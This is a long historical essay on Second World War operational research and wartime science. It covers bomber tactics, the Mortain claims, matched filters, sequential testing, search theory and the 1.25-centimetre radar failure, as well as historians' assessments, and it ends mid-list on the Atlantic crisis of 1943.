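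Dickins's section took no part in this kind of argument. It left the effects of bombing on the German economy to another ministry and did not study whether one set of targets was better than another. Its scientists could advise Harris on how to reach Berlin with fewer losses, but not on whether to attack it. Dyson counts 16 heavy attacks on the city in the winter of 1943 to 1944, in which Bomber Command lost 492 bombers while industrial production there went on rising.

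### Information rather than advice

Dyson blames Dickins for this silence, writing that he gave Harris "information rather than advice" and never seriously questioned his tactics or strategy. Blackett could threaten to resign because he was an eminent scientist with a university post to return to, and admirals respected him as a former naval officer. Dickins, a career civil servant, had neither advantage. In an interview, *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, Dyson said that somebody needed to tell the command its basic strategy was wrong, and that nobody ever did.

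Dyson's most specific example concerns gun turrets. He and his superior, Reuben Smeed, wanted to remove two turrets from each heavy bomber and cut the crew from seven to five. They thought the bombers would fly 50 miles an hour faster and spend less time over Germany. Gunners rarely saw the fighters that shot them down, so the guns gave little protection. Dickins never pressed the proposal with Harris, and Dyson believes the change might have saved thousands of men.

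The section did question how much ammunition the bombers carried. According to the Air Ministry's history, heavy bombers had room for 18,000 rounds, which weighed over 1,000 pounds. The scientists found that 2,000 rounds were enough for the rear turret in 99 per cent of combats, and recommended carrying 3,000 there instead of up to 10,000. This saved weight without challenging the belief that gunners protected their crews. Blackett's method was good at finding small changes to existing practice like this one, whereas removing the turrets would have meant redesigning the aircraft and reorganising its crew.

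Dyson also doubted the gunners because experienced crews seemed to die as often as new ones. He reached this result with a method he had devised to test Monica, a radar that warned of aircraft behind. When *N* bombers of one type flew on a raid, *n* of them with Monica, and *L* failed to return, about *nL*/*N* of the lost aircraft should have carried Monica if it made no difference. Dyson subtracted this number from the actual losses among the aircraft with Monica and added up the differences for every raid and type of bomber. Separating the types mattered because Monica had gone mainly to Halifaxes, which had higher losses than Lancasters anyway. The total showed no benefit from Monica, and the same test showed none from experience.

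The Air Ministry's history reports the opposite. After heavy Halifax losses in the autumn of 1942, the section found that pilots who had flown fewer than three introductory trips lasted about two operations against main targets, while those who had flown six lasted about eight. Harris's command lengthened the training as a result. But the study covered only pilots who had gone missing, and Dyson's comparison of crews on the same raid was better designed. Both results may be right, since training could have helped in 1942 and mattered less later, when German fighters were firing upwards from beneath bombers whose crews never saw them. The section did not learn of these guns until too late, which Dyson calls its greatest failure.

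Dyson was a junior member of the section and was recalling events more than sixty years old, so his account of what Dickins said to Harris is weak evidence. The record of tactics shows that Dickins pressed some unwelcome advice, since the section defended close bomber streams against repeated doubts. Other reports were much milder than their findings warranted. The section found that only 11 per cent of the men missing in Lancasters survived as prisoners, compared with 29 per cent for Halifaxes. In a crew of seven, that is less than one survivor per lost Lancaster and about two per lost Halifax. The scientists suspected that the Lancaster's narrow body and poor rear escape hatch were the cause. They suggested that the authorities consider a new hatch, but the history mentions no result.

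Firmer advice could still fail if the equipment was late or defective. The section believed that fuel tanks exploded when a single shot lit the vapour inside, and wanted to fill the empty space with nitrogen. Bomber Command demanded the equipment for all its four-engined aircraft in April 1943. The first aircraft fitted with it did not fly on operations for another year, and the RAF then withdrew the equipment to fix its defects.

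### Counting wrecks in Normandy

The British army's No. 2 Operational Research Section landed in Normandy in June 1944 with 21st Army Group, the headquarters that commanded the British and Canadian armies. It began with five officers and was soon allowed three more. According to the section's own record, the Operational Research Group's *Operational Research in Northwest Europe* (1946), the scientists had unusual freedom. They lived apart from the headquarters, went where they liked and were often told only to have a look at a battle. Because they worked for the army, they could check the air force's claims without contradicting their own commander.

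On 7 August the Germans attacked with tanks near Mortain, hoping to reach the coast and cut off the American advance. When the mist cleared at about midday, RAF Typhoons attacked the tanks with rockets, flying 294 sorties by nightfall. *Typhoons in the Battle of Mortain, August 1944* (2019), which reprints the RAF's official narrative, lists the pilots' claims as 84 tanks in flames, 35 smoking and 21 damaged. American pilots' claims brought the total to 252 armoured vehicles.

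Investigators from the army section and its air force equivalent searched the ground between 12 and 20 August. They looked for holes, rocket craters and signs that a crew had blown up its own tank. They took bodies inside a tank as evidence that the crew had not destroyed it. One Panther stood on a road lined with rocket craters, but a bazooka had hit its ammunition and set it on fire. The army section found 78 armoured vehicles lost to all causes and concluded that the pilots had claimed about four times as many vehicles as were there. American guns and bazookas had knocked out most of the destroyed tanks.

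The RAF partly accepted this. In its narrative, it admitted that several pilots could claim the same tank, that pilots called almost any armoured vehicle a tank, and that the evidence on the ground did not support large claims for rockets. It still maintained that the air attack was perhaps the most decisive air operation of the campaign in north-west Europe. On the evening of the air attack, the chief of staff of the German Seventh Army reported that fighter-bombers had held up the German advance since 1 p.m., about when the first Typhoons arrived. The army section agreed that rockets had caused great confusion and hastened the German failure. The two sides disagreed much more about how many tanks the Typhoons destroyed than about whether they had helped to stop the Germans.

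*Typhoons in the Battle of Mortain, August 1944* also argues that the army section missed wrecks. Five days had passed, the investigators had found vehicles mainly in one small area, and the Germans might have towed some away. The section answered that prisoners knew of very little salvage and that a flight over the battlefield had revealed no more vehicles, though it also recorded that the flight was not a great success. The section probably did miss some wrecks, and some of the 56 tanks that pilots claimed only as damaged could have driven off. But the air force's investigators reached very similar conclusions from nearly the same evidence, so missed wrecks are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

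The quarrel went on long afterwards, and the army told its scientists to work with the air force's section on all later studies of air attack. The two groups argued over each report until they agreed on it, so neither service could dismiss the result. During the German offensive in the Ardennes that winter, they checked claims by American fighter-bomber pilots and found only one tank certainly destroyed by aircraft for every hundred claimed. Snow hid many tanks and limited the search, but not enough to explain so large a difference. A further study concluded that bombing railways and roads behind the front had done far more to stop the offensive. This conclusion is less secure than the count of wrecks because it rested mainly on timing. The advance halted about two days after the heavy bombing began.

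The army section was free to investigate but had little influence over plans. It wrote a simple guide to using heavy bombers in support of troops, but headquarters vetoed it as too contentious and outspoken. In August 1944 its officers worked through a night on a plan to trap the retreating Germans by cratering the roads to river crossings, but the Allies did not adopt it. When the officers surveyed the rivers later, they found that a late attempt to do the same had blocked few of the crossings. They believed that many fewer Germans would have escaped under their plan, but admitted that this was speculation.

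The section's work on locating enemy mortars fared better. Its report provided the factual basis for a new counter-mortar organisation, and *Counter-Mortar Operational Research in the 21 Army Group* (2017) describes the system as ultimately successful. Mortars were causing appalling casualties, and no commander's reputation depended on keeping the old methods.

Many other recommendations went unread because the people who could act on them were too busy for long reports. The section had relied on Brigadier Basil Schonland, the army group's scientific adviser and a friend of the senior staff, but he left for South Africa at the end of October 1944. Its officers concluded that investigators could hold low ranks as long as a senior scientist at headquarters took their findings to the commanders in person.

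## Theory that came out of the wartime programmes

The scientists in military headquarters rarely needed new mathematics. They got most of their results from arithmetic, some elementary probability and access to the records. But a few wartime problems had no existing method. Radar designers did not know the faintest echo any receiver could detect, and inspectors did not know how soon they could safely stop testing a batch of shells. Work on these problems produced theory that engineers and statisticians still use, though some of it came too late to affect the war.

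### Detecting an echo in noise

Every radio receiver adds noise, a random voltage that comes partly from the motion of electrons in its own circuits, and the echo from a distant aircraft can be weaker than this noise. More amplification does not help, because it strengthens both. The receiver can instead use a filter that passes only some frequencies, but a wide range of frequencies lets in more noise and a narrow range smears out a short pulse. In June 1943 Dwight North, an engineer at the American radio company RCA, worked out the filter that best balances these two effects.

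A filter's output at any moment is a weighted sum of the voltages that have recently reached it. The weights North found to be best follow the shape of the pulse, so the filter gives heavy weight to the received voltage when an echo would be strong and no weight when only noise could be present. Engineers call this a matched filter. When its output peaks, the ratio of echo power to average noise power is 2*E*/*N*₀, where *E* is the echo's energy and *N*₀ is the noise power per hertz of bandwidth.

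The proof is short. If *h* is the set of weights and *s* the echo, the echo contributes (∫*hs*)² to the output power and the noise contributes (*N*₀/2)∫*h*². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (∫*hs*)² is at most ∫*h*² × ∫*s*², where ∫*s*² is the echo's energy *E*. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore at most 2*E*/*N*₀, and the filter reaches this limit only when the weights are proportional to the echo.

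For a radar designer, this means detection depends on the energy of the pulse, not on its shape or peak power. A transmitter that sends 100 kilowatts for one microsecond can detect an aircraft at the same range as one that sends 50 kilowatts for two. The longer pulse is worse at separating two aircraft, because its echoes overlap when the targets are less than 300 metres apart, compared with 150 metres for the shorter pulse.

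The designer can also work out how strong an echo must be. Suppose a radar sends 1,000 one-microsecond pulses a second. Noise then has about a million separate chances each second to produce a false echo. To allow only one false echo a second, the designer must set the detection level so that noise exceeds it one time in a million. Noise exceeds a level *x*, measured on the same scale as 2*E*/*N*₀, with probability e^(−*x*/2), so *x* must be about 28. An echo with 2*E*/*N*₀ = 28 will exceed that level about half the time. If the receiver could add ten successive echoes exactly in step, each could be a tenth as strong, and the range would rise by 78 per cent.

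According to *An Analysis of the factors which determine signal/noise discrimination in pulsed-carrier systems* (North, 1963), adding the echoes in this way, before the receiver strips out the carrier wave, is the best method in theory but faces serious practical obstacles. One is that a magnetron starts each pulse at an unpredictable point in its cycle. Wartime operators instead added echoes by eye, as successive traces built up on the screen. George Uhlenbeck, who led the Rad Lab's theorists, and the physicist James Lawson studied this and published the results in their book *Threshold Signals*. The echo strength an operator needed fell roughly with the square root of the number of pulses. With a hundred pulses, each echo could be about a tenth as strong as with one, whereas perfect addition would have allowed a hundredth.

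The Harvard physicist John Van Vleck and his student David Middleton independently derived the matched filter while comparing the reception of signals by eye, ear and meter. *The ubiquitous matched filter* (2012) traces their 1946 paper to work Middleton did in 1943.

North's result probably did little for wartime radar. An ordinary tuned circuit, adjusted to the best bandwidth for a rectangular pulse, achieves about 81 per cent of his ratio, which reduces the range by only 5 per cent. Designers who found the best bandwidth by trial were already close to the limit. The report was also secret, and Blake (1963) writes in *Preface to North paper* that most engineers could not readily get it until a journal reprinted it twenty years later. The theorem mattered more when designers began to send long coded pulses, which carry a lot of energy but need a filter matched to the code to compress them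 into a sharp echo.

### When to stop testing

Ordnance inspectors accepted or rejected production lots by testing a sample. The usual plan fixed the sample size in advance, but an experienced officer could often see long before the end that a lot was very good or very bad. Every extra test used up ammunition and time. The Navy asked the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University whether inspectors could stop early and, if so, when.

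Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) lists Milton Friedman, Harold Hotelling, Leonard Savage and Abraham Wald among the group's members, and Allen Wallis as its director. The group began as an effort to simplify a British theory of air combat for American officers. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, its first study compared two ways of arming a fighter that attacked a bomber from behind, with eight half-inch machine guns or four 20-millimetre cannon. The machine guns came out better under four of five assumptions about the bomber's vulnerability to damage, and the cannon had a 20 per cent advantage under the fifth. The study could not settle the choice, but it showed that the officers needed to measure this vulnerability.

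Wallis and Friedman tried the stopping problem and passed it to Wald. His solution, the sequential test, keeps a running ratio of two probabilities. On top is the chance of getting the results so far if the lot is bad, and underneath is the chance of getting them if the lot is good. The inspector chooses two tolerable risks, α for rejecting a good lot and β for accepting a bad one, and then follows a simple rule after each item:

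- reject the lot if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α;
- accept it if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α);
- otherwise test another item.

With both risks at 5 per cent, the upper limit is 0.95/0.05 = 19. By the definition of the ratio, a bad lot is at least 19 times as likely as a good one to produce any given set of results that reaches this limit. A bad lot reaches it about 95 per cent of the time, so a good lot can reach it at most about 5 per cent of the time. The lower limit, 1/19, follows in the same way.

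Suppose a good lot has 5 per cent duds and a bad lot 20 per cent. Each dud multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each sound shell multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Three duds in a row raise the ratio to 64, so the inspector rejects the lot after three tests. Eighteen sound shells in a row lower it below 1/19, so the inspector accepts the lot. If one shell is a dud, acceptance takes 27 tests.

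A plan with a fixed sample needs 50 shells to keep both risks under 5 per cent, and it rejects the lot if six or more are duds. For the sequential test, Wald's approximate formula gives an average of 28 shells for a good lot and 19 for a bad one, savings of 44 and 62 per cent. The true averages are slightly higher because the likelihood ratio usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. Savings of about half are typical. A lot of middling quality takes about 36 shells on average in this example, and an unlucky run can go past 50.

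Thousands of wartime production plants used sequential testing, apparently with great success, according to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*. Wald built on the practice of inspectors, who already stopped tests early when the result seemed obvious, and worked out when they were right to do so. He devised the method for testing US weapons, and it has since spread far beyond ordnance, but Medlin, Dennis and colleagues found that the US Defense Department has underused it in recent testing.

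### Searching an area of sea

Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in Philip Morse's US Navy group, worked out the chance that a patrol would find a submarine. An aircraft's radar or lookouts cover a strip of effective width *w*, so at speed *v* for time *t* the aircraft sweeps an area *wvt*. If it never covered the same water twice, its chance of finding a submarine somewhere in an area *A* would be *wvt*/*A*. Real patrols overlap because navigators drift off course and submarines move.

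Koopman's formula takes the case where the overlap is completely random. Cut the aircraft's track into *n* short pieces and scatter them over the area. Each piece misses the submarine with probability 1 − *wvt*/(*nA*), and as the pieces get shorter and more numerous, the chance that all of them miss approaches e^(−*wvt*/*A*). The chance of finding the submarine is therefore

*P* = 1 − e^(−*wvt*/*A*)

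An aircraft that flies at 120 knots for six hours and sweeps a strip five nautical miles wide covers 5 × 120 × 6 = 3,600 square nautical miles. In a square of sea of the same area, 60 nautical miles on each side, *wvt*/*A* is 1 and the chance of detection is 63 per cent. Perfectly spaced parallel tracks would make detection certain. A second aircraft flying independently raises the chance to 86 per cent and a third to 95 per cent, so the third adds only 9 percentage points while flying as much as the first. If the submarine surfaces at random moments for a third of the time, the effective width falls to a third and one aircraft's chance drops to 28 per cent.

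Koopman's formula gives a cautious estimate for a well-planned patrol, since good navigation does better than random flying. Planners could also work backwards from the number of sightings to estimate *w*. Coastal Command's scientists had related sightings to flying in much the same way for their anti-submarine patrols over the Bay of Biscay.

Some of the theory was ready in time to be useful during the war. The Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report* (1945) lists search problems among the Navy group's research from April 1942. Koopman's full account did not appear until 1946. Kishi and Iida (1971) write that few outsiders noticed it, partly because it was secret at first and dealt only with naval operations. Koopman later published parts of it in a journal. Rescue services then brought his work to a wider public, and *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory* records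 that it went into the first edition of the American national search and rescue manual.

### Waveguides and gun predictors

Microwave radars carry power through hollow metal pipes called waveguides. Edward Purcell, who led a group at the Rad Lab, told Bryant (1991), in *Edward M. Purcell*, that the lab's physicists learned to use waveguides mostly by trial and error. He said William Hansen of Stanford also helped, coming every week for a time to lecture.

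Near a junction, such as a bend, a slot or a narrow opening, the electric and magnetic fields are very complicated, and the equations usually could not be solved exactly. Julian Schwinger, a theorist in his twenties, concentrated on what happens further along the pipe. Only one simple wave survives there, so a designer needs only a few numbers, which describe how much of the wave the junction reflects and how much it delays the rest. Schwinger found formulas for these numbers in which an error in the assumed field has only a second-order effect, so a guess that is 10 per cent wrong gives an answer that is wrong by roughly 1 per cent.

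Julian Schwinger's waveguide theory let engineers treat a junction much as they would treat a coil or a capacitor. The laboratory used the results during the war, and Schwinger's colleague Nathan Marcuvitz collected them in the *Waveguide Handbook*. Schwinger later said the work had taught him to separate what an experiment can measure from the inner details it cannot, and he credited it with shaping his post-war theory of electrons and light.

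Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, worked on the gun director's task of predicting from a noisy radar track where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived some twenty seconds later. He treated the track as a random signal whose statistical properties stay constant over time. His prediction was a weighted sum of past readings, and he derived the equation for the weights that minimize its average squared error. These weights depend on how strongly the track's values at different times are correlated.

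In trials on recorded aircraft tracks, Wiener's predictor did little better than simpler ones. A simplified case suggests why. Suppose a bomber weaves about a straight course, and the correlation between its sideways position now and its position *T* seconds later is e^(−*T*/10). The best prediction of its deviation in two seconds is 82 per cent of its present deviation, which cuts the typical error by 43 per cent compared with assuming it is on the straight course. For a prediction twenty seconds ahead, no weighted sum of past positions can cut the error by more than about 1 per cent. Wiener's theory gave the best possible answer, but the past track was little help in predicting how the pilot would turn during a shell's flight.

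The NDRC did not renew Norbert Wiener's contract because it judged his work on anti-aircraft fire insufficiently practical. Warren Weaver, who ran its fire control section and later its mathematics panel, wanted methods that crews could use soon, even if they were imperfect. He was probably right about anti-aircraft fire, and the decision did little harm to the theory. Wiener had already described it in a secret 1942 report, which he published in 1949. The theory became a foundation of modern signal processing.

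### The failure at 1.25 centimetres

Purcell's group worked on the Rad Lab's 1.25-centimetre sets, whose beam was meant to be about two and a half times narrower than that of the 3-centimetre sets. The Columbia Radiation Laboratory made the magnetrons, which operated at slightly different wavelengths. To make the parts fit together, the two laboratories met at Columbia and agreed on a single wavelength. Purcell told Bryant that they chose 1.25 centimetres because the tubes already operated close to it and it was easy to remember.

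The group had an experimental set on a roof and measured its echo from a water tower six miles away. As Purcell remembered it, the parts kept improving in the spring of 1943, but the range kept getting shorter. The air was growing more humid, and water vapour has an absorption peak at a wavelength of about 1.35 centimetres.

Accounts differ on whether anyone had warned the group about the absorption. Anderson (1987), in *John Hasbrouck Van Vleck*, writes that Van Vleck discovered the problem while the radar was still a proposal. Van Vleck, the chief theorist at Harvard's jamming laboratory, spent part of 1942 and 1943 at the Rad Lab. In Purcell's 1991 account, Van Vleck seems to have identified the absorption only after the radar's range had fallen. But Purcell had earlier told Sullivan (1977), in *Interview with Edward Mills Purcell*, that the group could have known about the absorption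 line if it had read one of Van Vleck's papers.

Anderson was Van Vleck's student and wrote in his praise, while Purcell was recalling events more than thirty years old and blamed himself rather than Van Vleck. Most likely, Van Vleck had published or circulated the essential theory but nobody in Purcell's group connected it with the choice of wavelength. A precise forecast would have been hard, because even a search of the water molecule's known energy levels for a pair with the right gap could not have given the exact wavelength. But a rough warning would have been enough. Purcell thought a wavelength of 1.6 or 1.8 centimetres would have avoided most of the trouble and kept much of the gain in sharpness. The Rad Lab's openness, which DuBridge considered one of its strengths, did not prevent the mistake.

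Absorption did more harm at longer range. If humid air absorbs 7 per cent of the power in each kilometre, a signal reflected from three kilometres away travels six kilometres and loses about a third of its power, which shortens the radar's range by roughly a tenth. A signal reflected from 20 kilometres away loses about 94 per cent. Purcell therefore thought the military had overreacted, because sets at this wavelength suited only short-range work anyway. His group built one that could detect a mortar shell at 2,000 yards, so that gunners could trace it back to the mortar, but he did not think it reached service.

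The failure did more for physics than a working radar would have. Several teams rushed to measure the absorption. At Columbia, Willis Lamb filled a copper-lined room with steam and worked out how quickly microwave energy died away in it from how much it heated detectors hung from the ceiling. Robert Dicke, in Purcell's group, used a receiver he had invented, the radiometer, which switched rapidly between the signal from the aerial and the noise from an object of known temperature. Only the difference between them varied at the switching rate, so he could pick out extremely faint signals. The receiver was so sensitive that a lit cigarette held to the end of the waveguide sent the meter off its scale. Dicke worked out how much the air absorbed by tilting his aerial towards different parts of the sky while balloons measured the humidity.

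Van Vleck and Victor Weisskopf also had to correct the accepted theory of how collisions between molecules broaden an absorption line. Anderson calls the resulting paper one of the chief tools for interpreting the postwar experiments.

### What the physicists took home

At Bell Laboratories, Charles Townes had been building his own 1.25-centimetre radar when the absorption ruined it. Townes (2010) recalls in *Development of the physics of microwaves* that studying the problem showed him that microwaves could measure molecular structure very precisely. After the war he persuaded Bell to let him try this on ammonia. Surplus radar parts made such experiments cheap, and laboratories at Oxford, Harvard, Duke and elsewhere took up microwave spectroscopy within a few years. Townes moved to Columbia, and in the 1950s he and his students used ammonia to build the maser, a microwave amplifier that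 led to the laser.

Nuclear magnetic resonance followed even sooner. In a magnetic field, hydrogen nuclei absorb radio waves of one particular frequency, which is proportional to the strength of the field. The absorption is very weak, but Purcell, Robert Pound and Henry Torrey detected it just before Christmas 1945, while still on the Rad Lab's payroll. They worked at Harvard, where they could borrow a large enough magnet. Purcell told Henriksen (1982), in *Interview of Edward Purcell*, that they chose 30 megahertz because radar receivers used that frequency and the equipment was available. That frequency requires a field of about 0.7 tesla. Years of radar work had also taught them to calculate whether a signal would rise above the noise, so they knew the experiment was worth trying. Felix Bloch's group at Stanford detected the effect independently, and Bloch and Purcell shared the 1952 Nobel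 Prize in Physics. MRI scanners now use the same effect.

Not all wartime work proved useful later. A shallow layer of moist air over the sea sometimes traps microwaves, making them follow the curve of the Earth, and this mattered a great deal to naval radar. Purcell told Sullivan that the problem took an enormous amount of theoretical work, and that Harvard's Mark I computer spent most of its time calculating one of the functions needed. The military would have kept paying for this research in peacetime. Purcell thought the sensible physicists were those who dropped it, among them E. G. Bowen, who had brought British radar experience to MIT and later ran an Australian laboratory that became a leader in radio astronomy.

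The last job of the staff who stayed at MIT after the war was to write down what they had learned. Purcell gave Rabi most of the credit for the idea, and Louis Ridenour organised the work as editor. The *Radiation Laboratory Series* ran to 28 volumes, including the index, and covered subjects from aerials and waveguides to mechanical computers. Purcell, Pound and Torrey discovered nuclear magnetic resonance while they were assigned to write their volumes.

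Engineers kept using the books for decades. Hackaday describes a company that bought the full set in the late 1980s, where colleagues argued over who had taken the volume on aerials. A reader of that article added that he had used volume 14 to solve a design problem in a late-1990s product. Only some of the volumes lasted so well, and the one on computing with mechanical linkages soon became a curiosity. Still, the series reached far more people than North's or Koopman's report in the same years. The laboratory paid its staff to write while they remembered the details, and published the results openly.

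### How much was already known in 1940

Robert Oppenheimer argued after the war that physicists had learned little of importance from it. He compared their wartime work to shaking a tree full of ripe fruit, and said the real discoveries dated from the decades before. Some of the cases support him. Van Vleck could explain the water line because he had spent the 1920s and 1930s on the quantum theory of molecules, and other physicists had already measured the infrared spectrum he needed. Microwave spectroscopy also existed before the war. In *Electromagnetic Waves of 1.1 cm Wave-Length and the Absorption Spectrum of Ammonia*, Cleeton and Williams of the University of Michigan had reported in 1934 that ammonia absorbs most strongly at 1.25 centimetres. Dutch physicists at Leiden were approaching magnetic resonance by another route. In these fields the war mainly provided better equipment, and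 people who knew how to use it, for research that was already well under way. It also took most of those people away from basic research for five years.

The argument is weaker for detection, inspection and search. The mathematics in all three was old, and Wald built on statistical tests from the 1930s. But people had not put the questions in that form until radar designers, the Navy's inspectors and its submarine hunters needed answers. Someone would probably have asked them eventually. The war made them urgent and brought able mathematicians into contact with the people who had the problems.

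Some scientists' freedom to follow ideas with no obvious use also mattered. Purcell said that the Rad Lab had no formal policy on fundamental research, but that Rabi protected his group's freedom to try things. Dicke's radiometer came out of that freedom. But in the early 1950s, when Townes had spent almost two years on the maser, Rabi and a colleague came to his laboratory at Columbia and told him to stop wasting the department's money. Townes carried on, and the maser worked soon afterwards.

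## Historians on how much operational research achieved

Most of the first people to assess operational research had taken part in it, and several of them wanted to extend it after the war. J. D. Bernal, a Marxist crystallographer who had advised Combined Operations, the headquarters that planned landings, made the largest claim. According to OR/MS Today's *History of OR* (2015), he argued in 1945 that operational research marked a new epoch in which people could plan human progress intelligently. Ellis Johnson, who ran the US Army's operations research office, suggested in 1951 that the White House needed its own operations research group.

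Sir Henry Tizard wanted central direction of military research. When the Chiefs of Staff asked for his views at the end of the war, he proposed that the government appoint a permanent scientific adviser, who would have a small planning staff and chair a committee of senior officers. The Chiefs agreed and set up the Committee on Defence Research Policy.

Participants also wrote many of the early books. The INFORMS bibliography includes A. P. Rowe's account of radar (1948), Watson-Watt's *Three Steps to Victory* (1957) and Blackett's collected essays (1962). The Air Ministry's 1963 history is more sober, but it relies mainly on the sections' own postwar accounts. At about the time those accounts were written, the ministry was asking the section heads what should become of operational research in peacetime, so they had a reason to present it well.

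The history also collects tributes from four air chief marshals, Harris, Leigh-Mallory, Douglas and Slessor, who all wanted to keep operational research after the war. Harris had dismissed Blackett's case for sending bombers to the Atlantic, yet he wrote that fighting a modern war without an operational research section would be "unthinkable". Slessor thought operational research could supplement a commander's strategic judgement but never replace it. The tributes are good evidence that commanders found their scientists useful, but weak evidence of how much the scientists achieved, since no commander had fought the same campaign without them. Also, by Dyson's account, the section Harris praised never questioned his strategy.

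The Navy's official historians worked under tighter limits. Waters, who joined the Admiralty's historical section in January 1946, recalls an order not to criticise any person, policy or institution, even by implication. Staff at Liverpool had burned the plots of U-boat movements on the night of the victory celebrations. Waters and his colleague Freddy Barley learned about the breaking of German codes only as they were finishing their writing, and saw Blackett's papers only afterwards. The codebreaking stayed secret from the public until the 1970s, so early published accounts could not compare its contribution with that of operational research.

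### How much was new

Later historians tried to explain the scientists more than to praise them. In *Scientists and the State*, Fortun and Schweber argue that the Second World War changed science irreversibly, because the contribution of engineers and physicists gave them a new relationship with the state. They had used operations research as their case in a 1993 article. If they are right, saying that scientists had helped win battles also supported scientists' claim to influence in government. This is a reason to check the participants' accounts, but it does not make them false.

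Thomas (2007), in *The heuristics of war*, asks whether operational research was really the application of "scientific method", as many of its founders said. He argues that military planners already used technically sophisticated rules of thumb, which the scientists learned and examined without trying to replace. In a 1953 lecture that Thomas quotes in CASTAC's *Negotiating Expertise*, Blackett similarly denied that operational research was a case of "the bright scientist suddenly intervening and telling the experts [the officers] what to do". Thomas adds that the work involved little mathematical modelling, and that the groups included lawyers, actuaries and schoolteachers.

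Coastal Command's record partly supports Thomas. Its staff already knew that surfaced U-boats were the best targets, and airmen had asked for lighter paint before the scientists recommended it. Waters similarly says that English and Dutch naval commanders had used large convoys since the seventeenth century, and that Blackett's team proved "with great labour mathematically" what those commanders had known from practice.

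But the Navy of 1942 did not act on that knowledge, and its doctrine favoured smaller convoys. Aircrews were also badly wrong about where their depth charges fell, and the Air Staff was wrong about the best height for radar searches. In these cases the scientists did more than clarify what officers believed. Thomas explains well how the scientists worked and why officers could accept their advice, but leaves open how often that advice improved a decision.

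Scientists could also make the Navy's information worse. Early in the war, Churchill told the Admiralty to compile its shipping statistics to show the value of armed escort. According to Waters, Cherwell later made the Naval Staff go back to counting a ship as a convoy loss even if it was sunk after its escort had left. In an invented example, U-boats sink 10 of 1,000 escorted ships and 20 of 200 ships without escort, so the loss rates are 1 and 10 per cent. If half of the 20 had started out in convoy and are counted as convoy losses, the rates become about 2 and 5 per cent, and most of the apparent advantage of an escort disappears. Waters blames Cherwell strongly but had not found the file that would settle who was responsible.

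After the war, enthusiasts tried to move operational research into industry. Managers, cost accountants and management consultants were already studying the same problems, and Thomas thinks the profession survived because it offered useful mathematical tools such as linear programming. Almost none of these tools came from the wartime sections, which suggests that the general method had no great advantage over existing expertise. Stephen Budiansky's *Blackett's War* (2013) explains the postwar disappointment differently. He argues that people usually agreed in wartime on what counted as success, such as sinking a U-boat or saving a ship, but did not agree in social policy. If he is right, the failure of operational research to spread after 1945 is weak evidence of how well it worked in the war.

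### The government's own scientists

David Edgerton, a historian of technology and the British state, thinks the usual account gives university scientists too much credit. In an interview for The Santiago Boys, he says that scientific civil servants working on radio and weapons began operational research, and that academics such as Blackett, Bernal and the anatomist Solly Zuckerman came later. The backgrounds of the RAF's earliest operational researchers support his account, since Larnder, E. C. Williams and Dickins all came from government service.

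Edgerton's larger objection is that developing new weapons was more important wartime work for scientists than operational research. He says that Bernal and Tizard later played this down, and that Bernal valued operational research because he saw it as a way to plan an economy without market prices. Imperial College London's *Technologies of War and Peace* similarly describes a wide range of people developing weapons, including industrial researchers, inventors and military officers. Rowe, who ran the main British radar laboratory, and Harold Roxbee-Cox, who supervised the jet engine programme, were both Imperial graduates.

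Edgerton's *Britain's War Machine* portrays the government as already modern and willing to take expert advice, according to a review in *Reviews in History*. Edgerton also rejects C. P. Snow's picture of Tizard as good and Cherwell as evil. The *Times Higher Education* reviewer agrees that Cherwell kept Churchill well informed on matters from nutrition to raw materials, but thinks Cherwell's influence was mostly harmful.

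Staffing figures support Edgerton's view of the balance of effort. At the end of March 1945, the RAF's home and overseas commands had 200 scientific officers in operational research. The Rad Lab alone had about six times as many scientists and engineers that summer.

A small staff could still have had a large effect. The RAF had about a million people, so 200 scientists were one in 5,000, but their advice applied to whole forces. If 25 scientists find a way to get 10 per cent more useful flying from 400 aircraft, they have in effect added 40 aircraft and their crews. Factories and training schools would need far more than 25 people to supply that many.

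The Allies won other campaigns with very little operational research. The RAF's Middle East section reached full strength only after El Alamein. In South-East Asia, Admiral Mountbatten repeatedly asked for scientists but got few. As the war against Japan entered its final stage, the air command there had about 15 civilian scientists and seven service officers for an area stretching from India to Burma and Ceylon, and the Navy had no comparable team. The scientists who studied air attacks in Burma concluded that the attacks had played an important part, but warned that the failed attack on India and the approaching end of the war in Europe had also hurt Japanese morale.

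### The crisis of March 1943

The strongest claim for operational research concerns the Atlantic. In his book's subtitle, as listed by INFORMS, Budiansky credits Blackett's scientists with defeating the U-boats and making warfare scientific. The historian Paul Kennedy, in a book discussed in Standpoint's *Boffins and other Backroom Boys*, credits the Allied victory more broadly to many kinds of "engineers" who solved the main operational problems.

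If the Allies came close to defeat in the Atlantic, even a modest improvement from the scientists could have been decisive. The argument that the Allies nearly lost rests largely on the events of March 1943. Syrett counts 27 Allied ships lost to enemy action in the Atlantic in January, 46 in February and 82 in March. He thinks that if the Allies had failed to beat the U-boats that year, Britain might have been neutralised and an invasion of Europe in 1944 would have been impossible. Stephen Roskill, the Navy's official historian, wrote that the Admiralty had considered abandoning convoys.

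Lloyd and colleagues looked for evidence of this and found no contemporary document, only two later sources. A naval report from December 1943 stated that it had "appeared possible" that convoys would stop being effective. Captain Neville Lake, a staff officer in Liverpool, remembered in his memoir that a visitor from the Admiralty had mentioned a paper on the subject. Lloyd and colleagues could not trace the paper, and the minutes of the Cabinet's anti-U-boat committee contain no sign of such a plan.

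According to *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, Duncan Redford argued in 2007 that historians had exaggerated the March crisis and that the real one came in 1940 and 1941. The naval historian Clay Blair calculated that U-boats sank only about 8 per cent of the ships in eastbound convoys in March. In a letter of 23 March, Admiral Horton described his job as "pretty sombre up to date", but he was already hopeful because reinforcements were coming. His letter shows that the Navy felt March was a very bad month, but the evidence that the convoy system was close to collapse is much weaker.

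In May the Allies sank about forty U-boats, and Dönitz withdrew the rest from the North Atlantic. Fisher tries to explain this sudden change by looking for what had changed between March and May:

- Codebreakers had been reading the U-boats' messages again since December, apart from temporary gaps.
- British escorts had carried 10-centimetre radar and equipment for locating U-boats' radio signals since early 1942. Well-equipped groups still lost 22 ships from two convoys in mid-March, and their warships sank no U-boats.
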